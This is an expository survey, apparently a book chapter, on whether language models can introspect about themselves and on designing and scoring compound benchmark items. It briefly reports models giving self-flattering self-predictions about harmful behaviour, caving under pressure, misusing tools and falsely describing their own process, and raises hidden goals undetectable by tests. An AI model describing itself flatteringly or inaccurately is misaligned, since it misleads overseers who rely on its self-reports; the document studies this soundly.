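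"Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language" tested 21 open-weight models on pairs of sentences, focusing on 294 pairs where the models disagreed enough to show whether each model predicted itself better than it predicted others. The correlation between stated judgements and probabilities never exceeded 0.25, even within a single model. On average, it was only about 0.03 higher within a model than between largely unrelated models. After accounting for similarity between models, the researchers found no additional benefit from a model predicting itself. They got the same result for next-word prediction, including in nonsense sentences and random sequences where there was no correct answer for the models to share.

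The closest comparisons in this study have little power to detect privileged access. They compare versions of the OLMo 2 models that differ only in the random seed used for training. These versions' probabilities were so alike that a judgement matching one would almost necessarily match the other. The low correlations within each model are better evidence against privileged access, because they show that a model's stated judgements contain little information about its own probabilities. But these models weren't trained in self-prediction, so the low correlations don't contradict the results of Binder and colleagues.

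### Asking about AI in general

Another way to test for self-knowledge is to ask the same question without referring to the model itself. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models how often they would behave in certain ways, such as giving up a correct answer under pressure or misusing a tool. They also asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". Across nine evaluations, they compared the predictions with how often each model behaved that way in different situations.

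| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description | 0.04 |
| Its answer about itself, after seeing the test questions | 0.24 |
| Its answer about AI agents in general, after seeing the test questions | 0.28 |
| Average of other models' answers about themselves, after seeing the test questions | 0.35 |
| Average of other models' actual behaviour | 0.53 |

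Blandfort and Pawar found that asking a model about AI in general worked as well as asking it about itself. They conclude that models' self-descriptions mostly reflect a general theory of how AI assistants behave.

The gap between 0.24 and 0.35 is partly due to averaging several models' answers, which cancels out some of their individual errors. A fairer comparison uses one model's answers at a time. On average, a model's answers had a correlation of 0.27 with its own behaviour and 0.25 with other models' behaviour, a difference of only 0.02.

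In some of the evaluations, self-knowledge could also add little. For knowledge questions, only about 4% of the reliably measurable variation was specific to a model, because models mostly find the same subjects hard. For tasks that involved following policies over long interactions with tools, the figure was as high as 97%. Self-prediction was poor there too, but the models saw only the opening of each interaction, and predicting how a long interaction will unfold is hard in any case.

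The self-predictions may still contain some self-specific information. After controlling for other models' behaviour, self-predictions made with the test questions still correlated with the model's behaviour at 0.12 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.20). This correlation could come from self-knowledge or from a useful reading of the questions that the other models' behaviour didn't reflect.

The one clear effect of asking a model about itself was that its answers became more flattering. Given only a description, models predicted harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points less often for themselves than for AI agents in general. Self-reports did not detectably improve from smaller models to Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, although the data can't rule out a small improvement.

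Training can improve self-prediction without giving a model privileged access. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict their own behaviour and, separately, each other's. The model trained on the other's behaviour did as well as the model trained on its own. Zeng and colleagues also improved self-prediction through training, but found no consistent advantage for a model predicting itself.

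These tasks concern changes in behaviour between prompts, whereas Binder and colleagues' successes involved short responses to a single prompt. Self-simulation could explain the difference, since a model can compute one short response more easily than it can compare its behaviour across many situations.

### Can a classifier that sees only the input do as well?

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) argues that evidence for introspection in a strong sense must meet two conditions. The first is privileged access, so the model must not be able to succeed using cues in the input alone. The second is second-order computation, meaning that the model's report must come from a representation of its own processing, such as "my answer was a guess", and not just from processing the task.

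They first re-examined an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues (2025), in which models read sentences such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried". Ji-An's team sorted the sentences into two groups according to the model's internal activity. They showed the model some sentences with their group labels, then asked it to label new ones. To succeed, the model seemed to need knowledge of its own internal activity.

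But the labels could also reflect something visible in the sentences, such as whether they described an ethical violation. Singh and colleagues trained classifiers on the numerical codes that represent each sentence's words before the model processes them. For one way of making the labels, these classifiers predicted them at least as well as the models did. For the other, the researchers shuffled the original ethical labels, so that the resulting groups still depended on internal activity but no longer on ethics. The models' accuracy then fell almost to that of always choosing the more common label.

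The shuffling experiment is weaker evidence against introspection than the fall in accuracy suggests, because it produced an arbitrary pattern of internal activity. A system might be able to report meaningful internal states but not arbitrary ones, just as a person can report being hungry but not the combined activity of a random set of brain cells.

In a second experiment, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026) used prompts that contradicted what a model had learned, for example by claiming that the capital of France is Rome. The model had to predict, on a three-level scale, how strongly it internally held the learned belief and the prompt's claim. Classifiers that saw only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", again did as well as the model or better. In predicting the strength of the learned belief, the classifier scored 50% to Llama 3 70B's 46%, and 57% to Gemma 3 27B's 48%.

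The comparison is not quite equal, because the classifiers learned from up to 450 examples and the models from 30. The results show that the input contains enough information to do the task, so success doesn't establish privileged access. The models may not have used the input in the same way as the classifiers, though, and Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a different version of the task could require privileged access.

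### Mistaking a prompt for tampering

Another kind of experiment ensures that the relevant information is inside the model. Lindsey (2025), at Anthropic, added a pattern representing a concept to a model's internal activity, then asked whether the model detected an injected thought. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an example in which the concept was writing in capital letters. Claude models sometimes detected the change and named the concept, and they rarely reported an injected thought when nothing had been added.

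Singh and colleagues accept that this meets the first condition, since the text of the prompt doesn't reveal the injection. But they point out that "someone changed my internal activity" and "something is unusual" were true in exactly the same trials, so a model could succeed by detecting anything unusual.

To separate these explanations, they added a condition with no tampering, in which they wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to it. When the only possible answers were an injected thought or nothing, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B distinguished tampering from ordinary trials, as Claude had. But both models also often reported an injected thought in the prompt-only trials.

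That mistake is understandable, because neither available answer described what had happened. The researchers therefore added a third option, that the prompt had influenced the model. Llama still performed close to chance and chose tampering too often. Qwen also failed, but by usually answering that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B largely reproduced Lindsey's result with two options but failed with three.

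The experiment shows that success with two options doesn't establish awareness of tampering in particular. It is less clear how far the result applies to Claude, because Singh and colleagues couldn't test the Claude model that Lindsey used. They also acknowledge that a model could monitor its internal states without knowing whether a change came from the prompt or from tampering.

### Why accuracy cannot establish second-order computation

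Even a model that always distinguished tampering from a prompt might not meet the second condition. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that produces the sentence "my activations were altered" whenever the overall size of the internal activity exceeds some threshold. If tampering always raises the activity above that threshold, the reports will be accurate, but the rule needs no representation of the model's own processing.

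A model that monitors itself and one that infers its answers from general knowledge could give exactly the same reports, so accuracy can't distinguish them, however many trials the evaluator runs. Accuracy also can't distinguish self-monitoring from self-simulation, which gives a model information that others lack but requires only its ordinary processing. Using internal states isn't enough to count as introspection, since a model also uses them when it judges a film review to be positive.

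Singh and colleagues suggest looking for cases where the two explanations predict different reports. An evaluator could raise the activity without tampering, or tamper without raising it, and check whether the reports follow the activity or the tampering. It would also help if the model used the supposed representation for other purposes, such as lowering its confidence when its processing was abnormal. They consider such evidence stronger but not conclusive, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state represent another.

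### The case for introspection and weaker definitions

The negative results don't rule out privileged access in every task. Singh and colleagues describe an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues (2025) as the most carefully controlled positive result. Plunkett's group trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make choices for 100 imaginary people, each with random weights for the features of products such as refrigerators. The training data included the choices but not the weights.

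When asked how much each feature mattered, the models gave answers that correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights driving their choices. Guesses from models without this training correlated with those weights at only 0.10 and −0.01, so general knowledge of people's preferences doesn't explain the result. Training on accurate self-reports raised the correlations to about 0.75 for new kinds of choices.

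An outside observer could estimate the weights by watching many of the model's choices, so the model's access is privileged only relative to an observer who hasn't seen those choices. The models may also have stored facts about their preferences during training, rather than monitoring each decision as they made it. Still, a model's decisions and its ability to describe them can develop separately. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) found that accurate self-reports appeared suddenly in training, long after the models had learned to make the decisions. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks but not universal or reliable.

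Some researchers use a definition of introspection that doesn't require privileged access. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) count a self-report as introspective if it is accurate and the internal state it describes helped to cause it. This resembles the view that people know their own minds partly by interpreting their own behaviour, as they interpret other people's.

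The definition still excludes some self-reports, such as Gemini's claim that it read its poem about elephants aloud several times while revising it. Gemini could not have done this, and Comșa and Shanahan attribute the claim to imitation of human writers. But they accept a model's correct report that its sampling temperature is low if the model infers this from how predictable its writing is, because the temperature helped to produce that writing.

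Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this is like showing a patient a thermometer reading taken during sleep. The patient can correctly report a fever, but so can anyone else who sees the thermometer. They propose that introspection must be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

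They also found that four GPT and Gemini models nearly always reported a high temperature after a request for a "crazy" sentence and a low one after a request for a "factual" sentence, whatever the actual setting. Models were no better at judging their own temperature than other models were at judging it. But all the judgements were about as accurate as guessing, so this comparison shows only that neither the models themselves nor other models could reliably infer the temperature from these sentences.

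The definition of self-knowledge an evaluator needs depends on the claim being made. A memorised year is enough if a developer only wants a model to state its cutoff correctly. But if the developer wants to rely on a model's account of a hidden goal that outside tests can't detect, that account has to contain information the tests don't provide. A model that gets its cutoff wrong in the iodine question has failed only in the first sense, because it could have perfect access to its current internal states without ever having learned the year.

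## Designing and scoring compound items so that failures can be read

Most real tasks combine capacities. Someone checking a contract has to know some law, read closely, do arithmetic and notice what is missing. An evaluator who asks only questions that each test one capacity will avoid ambiguous failures but learn little about such tasks. Good scores on the parts don't guarantee success on the whole, as Karmim and colleagues found with two-step questions. A compound item is the right kind of question for finding out whether a model can do the whole task, but it is difficult to score.

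Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) argue in *GIM* that benchmark designers have neglected compound items. Designers usually make tests harder by asking for knowledge that few people have, which rewards memory, or by removing knowledge altogether, as ARC does with its coloured grids. But nobody has shown that skill with grids predicts skill at analysing a contract or planning a delivery operation. Their benchmark, the Grounded Integration Measure, has 820 original problems that rely on widely available knowledge and are hard because of what the solver must do with it. The authoring rules required that at least two of three leading models fail each problem, so the scores don't measure how often models fail at ordinary tasks of this kind.

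### Two problems from the Grounded Integration Measure

One problem is a variant of a famous river-crossing puzzle. You weigh 60 kg and your raft holds 70 kg. You must take a wolf and a goat (10 kg each) and a cabbage and a dove (1 kg each) across the river. You can't leave the wolf alone with the goat, or the goat alone with the cabbage. Holding the dove provides 5 kg of lift. You need at least three crossings. You take the goat, return alone, then take the wolf, cabbage and dove. That last load, including you, is 67 kg after subtracting the lift. A model that recites seven, the answer to the familiar version, is wrong.

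In the other problem, a historian shares a letter dated October 4, 1955 and asks where and when the meeting it mentions took place. The letterhead includes a ZIP code, but the United States didn't introduce ZIP codes until 1963. The model is supposed to notice this and warn the historian that the letter is probably not genuine.

Of the 820 problems, 528 have a rubric, which is a list of separately judged criteria (the median is six). For each criterion, a language model judges how fully the response meets it, from 0 to 1, and states its own confidence. The score for the problem is

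$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i c_i$$

where $n$ is the number of criteria, $s_i$ is the judgement on criterion $i$ and $c_i$ is the judge's confidence in it. Because the formula divides by the number of criteria and not by the total confidence, any doubt lowers the score. A response that fully meets every criterion gets only 0.8 if the judge is 80% confident. The other 292 problems have one mark for matching a reference answer.

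Four leading models of the time averaged 80% on the river puzzle and 48% on the letter.

### What a rubric can locate

In another problem, the model reads a long family story and has to identify who presents which gift to a child called Abby. The right answer is that Toby presents grandma's bracelet. To name Toby, the model must work out that Daphne, who won a race for the privilege, was not on the family's flight and so could not take part. To name the bracelet, it must work out that Toby's sister fetched the wrong bag. A single mark would not distinguish "Daphne presents the bracelet" from "Toby presents the earrings", since both are wrong. The rubric has separate criteria for the person and the object, so an evaluator can see which one the model got wrong, unless the scores have already been added together.

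The rubric is less informative for the letter. A model that accepts the letter as authentic fails all three criteria: noting that ZIP codes did not exist in 1955, that the letter is probably not authentic, and that the historian can't rely on it. The model may not have learned when ZIP codes began, or it may have failed to check the letterhead against that date. Patel and colleagues attribute these failures to a lack of vigilance. That is plausible, since the date is not obscure, but confirming it would require a component probe on when the United States introduced ZIP codes.

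Rubrics can also add requirements that are not in the question. Two of the four criteria for the river puzzle require the response to rule out solutions with one crossing and with two. A response that gives a valid three-crossing solution without discussing these alternatives gets about half marks, although the question asks only for the smallest number of crossings.

Some criteria are themselves compound. One problem requires five explanations of the infinite monkey theorem, each exactly 100 words long, for readers ranging from a child to an expert. (The theorem is that a monkey hitting keys at random forever would almost surely type any given text.) Each criterion tests both audience and length, as in "Explains the theorem to a child in exactly 100 words." This breaks the benchmark's rule that a criterion should test only one thing. Patel and colleagues report that models typically sacrifice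 one requirement to meet the other, but the criteria can't show which one a model missed.

Marks for individual criteria would be especially useful for a maze problem in which the model has to say whether a character turns left or right at each of five junctions. The rubric has one criterion for each turn and one for using a numbered list. According to the paper, the partial marks show that models often get the first few turns right and then lose track of which way the character is facing. However, the four models averaged 34%, or about two criteria out of six, while five random turns in a numbered list would average 58%. Some responses must have gone wrong in another way, perhaps by listing too few turns or by swapping left and right from the start. Patel and colleagues give only the average for this problem, so readers can't check which errors the models made.

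Marks for single criteria are also less reliable than totals. The researchers had five language models judge every response. The judges' estimates of the tested models' overall abilities had an average correlation of 0.996, compared with 0.896 for their marks on individual criteria. Agreement was lowest for problems about constraints, such as word limits, at 0.68 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The evidence is therefore good enough to rank models but weaker for explaining a particular response.

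### Why the category scores are so similar

Patel and colleagues summarise each model's performance as a single ability estimate, using a formula from item response theory (IRT) adapted to partial marks. They count a model run with different limits on its thinking as several test-takers, for a total of 53. They also estimate ability separately for seven categories of problem, including logical reasoning and world knowledge.

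The category estimates were typically within a few tenths of a unit of the overall estimate, while the test-takers spanned about three units. Patel and colleagues interpret the category scores as different views of a shared ability, not as scores on separable skills, because a typical problem makes several demands. Each problem has one main category but belongs to an average of 2.83.

This is a sensible way to read the scores, but the models' skills may be less even than their scores. Suppose a model has a reasoning ability of 1 and a knowledge ability of −1. If problems in the reasoning category depend 60% on reasoning and 40% on knowledge, the model's ability on them is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If the knowledge category has the reverse mix, its ability there is −0.2. The gap of 2 between the model's reasoning and knowledge abilities shrinks to 0.4 between the categories.

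The effect of extra thinking suggests that the problems measure more than one ability. If they measured only one, letting a model think for longer should raise its estimated ability by about the same amount on every kind of problem. Raising the thinking limit from low to high increased the average estimate by 0.81 on problems labelled "temporal reasoning" but by only 0.33 on those labelled "geography". Some of this difference could come from the formula fitting some problems badly. Still, changing the thinking limit, which affects reasoning more than knowledge, revealed a difference that was hard to see in the models' overall profiles.

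### Rating how much of each capacity an item requires

Another approach is to rate each item on every demand instead of assigning it to a category. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, did this for 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks and called the result ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"). GPT-4o rated each question on 18 demands from 0 (none) to 5 (very high), using a written scale with examples for every level. The demands include logical reasoning, five areas of knowledge and how unusual the question is. In the knowledge areas, levels 1 to 5 roughly match stages of education from elementary school to graduate study.

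The researchers then estimate a model's abilities on the same scales as the question's requirements, so that they can compare the two. In their example, a model has four abilities at levels 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question requires levels 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model should fail because its second ability is too low. But if the question also required level 3 of the first ability, both abilities would be too low, and the comparison couldn't show which one caused the failure.

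An ability would be easiest to estimate from questions that test nothing else, but ADeLe has very few of these. Zhou and colleagues therefore use the questions on which no other demand has a higher level than the one being measured. For knowledge of natural sciences, 3,785 of the 16,108 questions qualified. The researchers plot the model's success rate at each level of that demand and fit a falling curve. The ability is roughly the level at which the model succeeds half the time.

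Other demands can still have an equal level, which causes a problem for compound items. Suppose ADeLe had a scale for a model's knowledge of its own cutoff, which it lacks, and consider three questions with invented levels:

| Question | Science knowledge | Own cutoff | Arithmetic | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In what year did Courtois discover iodine? | 3 | 0 | 0 | 90% |
| How many years before your cutoff was iodine discovered? | 3 | 3 | 1 | 51% |
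| What is 2025 minus 1811? | 0 | 0 | 1 | 95% |

The compound question counts toward both science knowledge and the cutoff at level 3, but not toward arithmetic. The model's success rate for science at level 3 is the average of 90% and 51%, or about 71%. Without the pure question about iodine, it would be 51%, and the model would seem no better at science than at knowing its cutoff. The method therefore works best for demands that rarely occur at the same level in the same question. In ADeLe, many demands are correlated, a few with coefficients above 0.8.

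### What ADeLe predicts

Zhou and colleagues also used the ratings to predict whether each of 15 models, from the very weak Babbage-002 to OpenAI's o1, would answer particular questions correctly. For each model, they trained a standard statistical classifier on the 18 ratings plus a measure of how hard the answer was to guess. They compared it with a classifier that used numerical codes for the question's words, and with a Llama model trained to make predictions from the full text. The table gives the average AUC, weighted toward the more accurate models.

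| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Word codes | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from the same tasks | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Questions from new tasks | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 |

The ratings did best on unfamiliar material, which suggests that they describe something general about the questions. But the classifier used the ratings without the ability estimates, so its success is not evidence that the ability profiles are right. Six of the 18 demands predicted nearly as well as the full set, so the results can't establish that all 18 are distinct.

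### Are the ratings right?

To check GPT-4o's ratings, Zhou and colleagues took 50 questions for each demand. Three of the paper's authors rated each question, then discussed any large disagreements. The average agreement between GPT-4o and the human consensus was 0.86, on an index where random ratings would give about 0 and identical ones 1. By the index's usual formula, two raters with that score would typically differ by about 0.9 levels.

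A one-level difference in a rating can change which capacity a failure is attributed to. If GPT-4o gave the compound iodine question a 2 instead of a 3 for the cutoff, the question would count only toward science knowledge. The tested model's failures to recall its cutoff would then lower its science score but not its cutoff score.

ADeLe also gives a question the same level for every model, which can't be right for questions about the model itself, because their difficulty differs between models.

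The list of demands may also be incomplete. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, point out that models can have the necessary capacity and still fail because of a tendency, such as answering questions beyond their knowledge. More of a capacity normally helps, but a model can have too much or too little of a tendency, so in the paper's formula the chance of success is highest within a middle range of the tendency. A model that knows its cutoff but won't commit to a year would fail the iodine question because it is too cautious.

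The researchers had GPT-4.1 rate questions from six of ADeLe's benchmarks on three tendencies: taking risks, being sociable and answering beyond one's knowledge. Adding these ratings to the 18 demands raised the average AUC by 0.019 on benchmarks left out of training, with improvements for 10 of 12 models (p = 0.007). On new questions from familiar benchmarks, the gain was only 0.0015 and not statistically significant. The evidence that tendencies matter on these benchmarks is modest. Any three extra ratings might have helped, so a comparison with three unrelated ratings would be useful.

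### Eight versions of the iodine question

An evaluator who can rewrite a compound item can vary its parts instead of relying on ratings. The iodine question has three parts, and the evaluator can supply or withhold each one, which makes eight versions. Supplying the date or the cutoff takes one added sentence. Supplying the subtraction is harder, because the result would give away the answer. The evaluator could instead ask the model for the two years and have software subtract them.

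With the earlier success rates of 90% for the date, 60% for the cutoff and 95% for the subtraction, independent parts would give these results:

| Supplied | Success rate | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.513 | – |
| Date | 0.570 | 0.057 |
| Cutoff | 0.855 | 0.342 |
| Subtraction | 0.540 | 0.027 |
| Date and cutoff | 0.950 | 0.437 |
| Date and subtraction | 0.600 | 0.087 |
| Cutoff and subtraction | 0.900 | 0.387 |
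| All three | 1.000 | 0.487 |

Supplying one part corrects only the attempts in which nothing else went wrong. The three gains from supplying a single part add up to 0.426, but the model's failure rate is 0.487. The remaining 0.061 comes from attempts in which at least two parts failed, so it can't be attributed to any single part.

The versions with two parts supplied show which failures occurred together. For example, the chance that both the date and the cutoff fail while the subtraction succeeds is

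$$0.950 - 0.570 - 0.855 + 0.513 = 0.038$$

The same calculation gives 0.018 for the cutoff and the subtraction, and 0.003 for the date and the subtraction. That leaves 0.002 for all three. An evaluator who wants a single number for each part could divide each joint failure equally among the parts involved. The failure rate attributed to the cutoff would then be 0.371, to the date 0.078 and to the subtraction 0.038. Equal division is only a convention, because correcting just one of the failed parts would not have made the answer right.

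These calculations don't assume that the parts fail independently, which is an advantage over multiplying the scores of separate probes. But they assume that the model needs all three parts to answer correctly, and that each kind of help fixes one part without affecting the others. The written descriptions of the ARC puzzles may have violated the second assumption by making the reasoning easier too.

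Several checks can reveal such problems. If the evaluator supplies all three parts, any remaining failures must come from auxiliary demands such as reading the prompt or formatting the answer. Adding an irrelevant sentence, such as one giving the year someone discovered bromine, shows whether extra text alone changes the score. If the evaluator gives a false cutoff of 2020, a model that uses the supplied year should answer 209. If the calculated chance of a joint failure is clearly negative, at least one assumption must be wrong.

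The main drawback is the number of answers required. With 100 different discoveries per version, the gain from supplying the cutoff would have a margin of error of about 0.12, which is small enough to show that the cutoff is a serious obstacle. But the gain from supplying the subtraction is so small that reducing its standard error to half the gain would take about 2,700 questions per version, or nearly 22,000 answers across all eight versions. Asking the same questions in every version may reduce this number. The number of versions also doubles with each additional part, so a question with six parts would need 64.

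### Pure items and separate marks

Adding pure items lets the evaluator compare how well a model knows something with how well it uses it. When the prompt supplies the date and the subtraction, the model only has to recall its cutoff, and it succeeds 60% of the time. If it answers a plain question about its cutoff correctly 75% of the time, it sometimes knows the year but fails to use it in the longer question. Without the pure item, the evaluator might conclude that every failure came from not knowing the year.

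Two pure questions per part, along with the compound question, are enough in principle to separate the three attributes under the DINA model. Questions about dates and subtractions are easy to produce because a script can generate them from a table. Pure questions about vigilance or judgement are much harder to write, since telling a model to look for an error removes most of the need for vigilance.

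The evaluator can also ask the model to state both years along with its answer, and mark each part separately. If the model gives 1811, 2023 and 212, it has the wrong cutoff but has subtracted correctly. A rubric can easily miss the correct subtraction. The Grounded Integration Measure's guidelines require each criterion to include the expected value, so a criterion for the final answer would specify 214, and the model would lose two marks for one mistake. A fairer criterion would be that the answer equals the difference between the two years the model gave.

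Separate marks have a less obvious drawback, because asking for the years changes the task. Writing the years down may make them easier to combine, and the model may write different years from the ones it would otherwise have used. Running the question with and without this instruction would show how much it affects accuracy, but not whether the model reaches its answer in the same way.

Open-ended problems take much more work to mark. Each problem in the Grounded Integration Measure took about 11 person-hours to write, check and prepare for grading, for a total of roughly 9,000 hours. Judging every criterion separately takes over 4,000 language model calls each time a model attempts the full set.

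### Publishing the results for each item

If the evaluator publishes only an average, other researchers can't use any of these marks. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that benchmark results should include every item, response and score. They have started OpenEval, a public collection with over 225,000 items from 64 datasets and more than 8 million responses.

Jiang and colleagues give an example of a fault that total scores would hide. They grouped 1,000 simple deduction questions by which models got them right. One question states that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, then asks what Emily is afraid of. The questions formed three clusters, which largely matched the correct answers (mouse, wolf, cat or sheep). The scores therefore seem to depend on which animals the models tend to name as well as on deduction. Swapping the animals' names while keeping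 the logic would test this explanation.

Publishing the questions also makes it easier for developers to train on them, deliberately or by accident. Jacovi and colleagues proposed in 2023 that researchers encrypt test data or restrict access to it. Jiang and colleagues reply that secrecy favors whoever holds the data and that openness helps more people detect contamination. But detecting a leak doesn't make the leaked question usable again. Releasing the scores without the questions would offer some protection, but then nobody could have discovered that the clusters matched the answers.

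Patel and colleagues compromise by publishing 615 problems and keeping 205 private. If a model later does much better on the public problems than on the private ones, they can investigate whether it was trained on them. But they report only aggregate results for the private problems, so outsiders can't diagnose failures on a quarter of the benchmark.

The iodine question is easier to protect, because an evaluator can publish one set of discoveries and keep another for later tests. New discoveries don't protect the cutoff, which is the same year in every question. If a developer trains a model on the published answers, the model may learn its cutoff from them. It would then know the year, but a higher score would no longer be evidence that it had worked the year out for itself.
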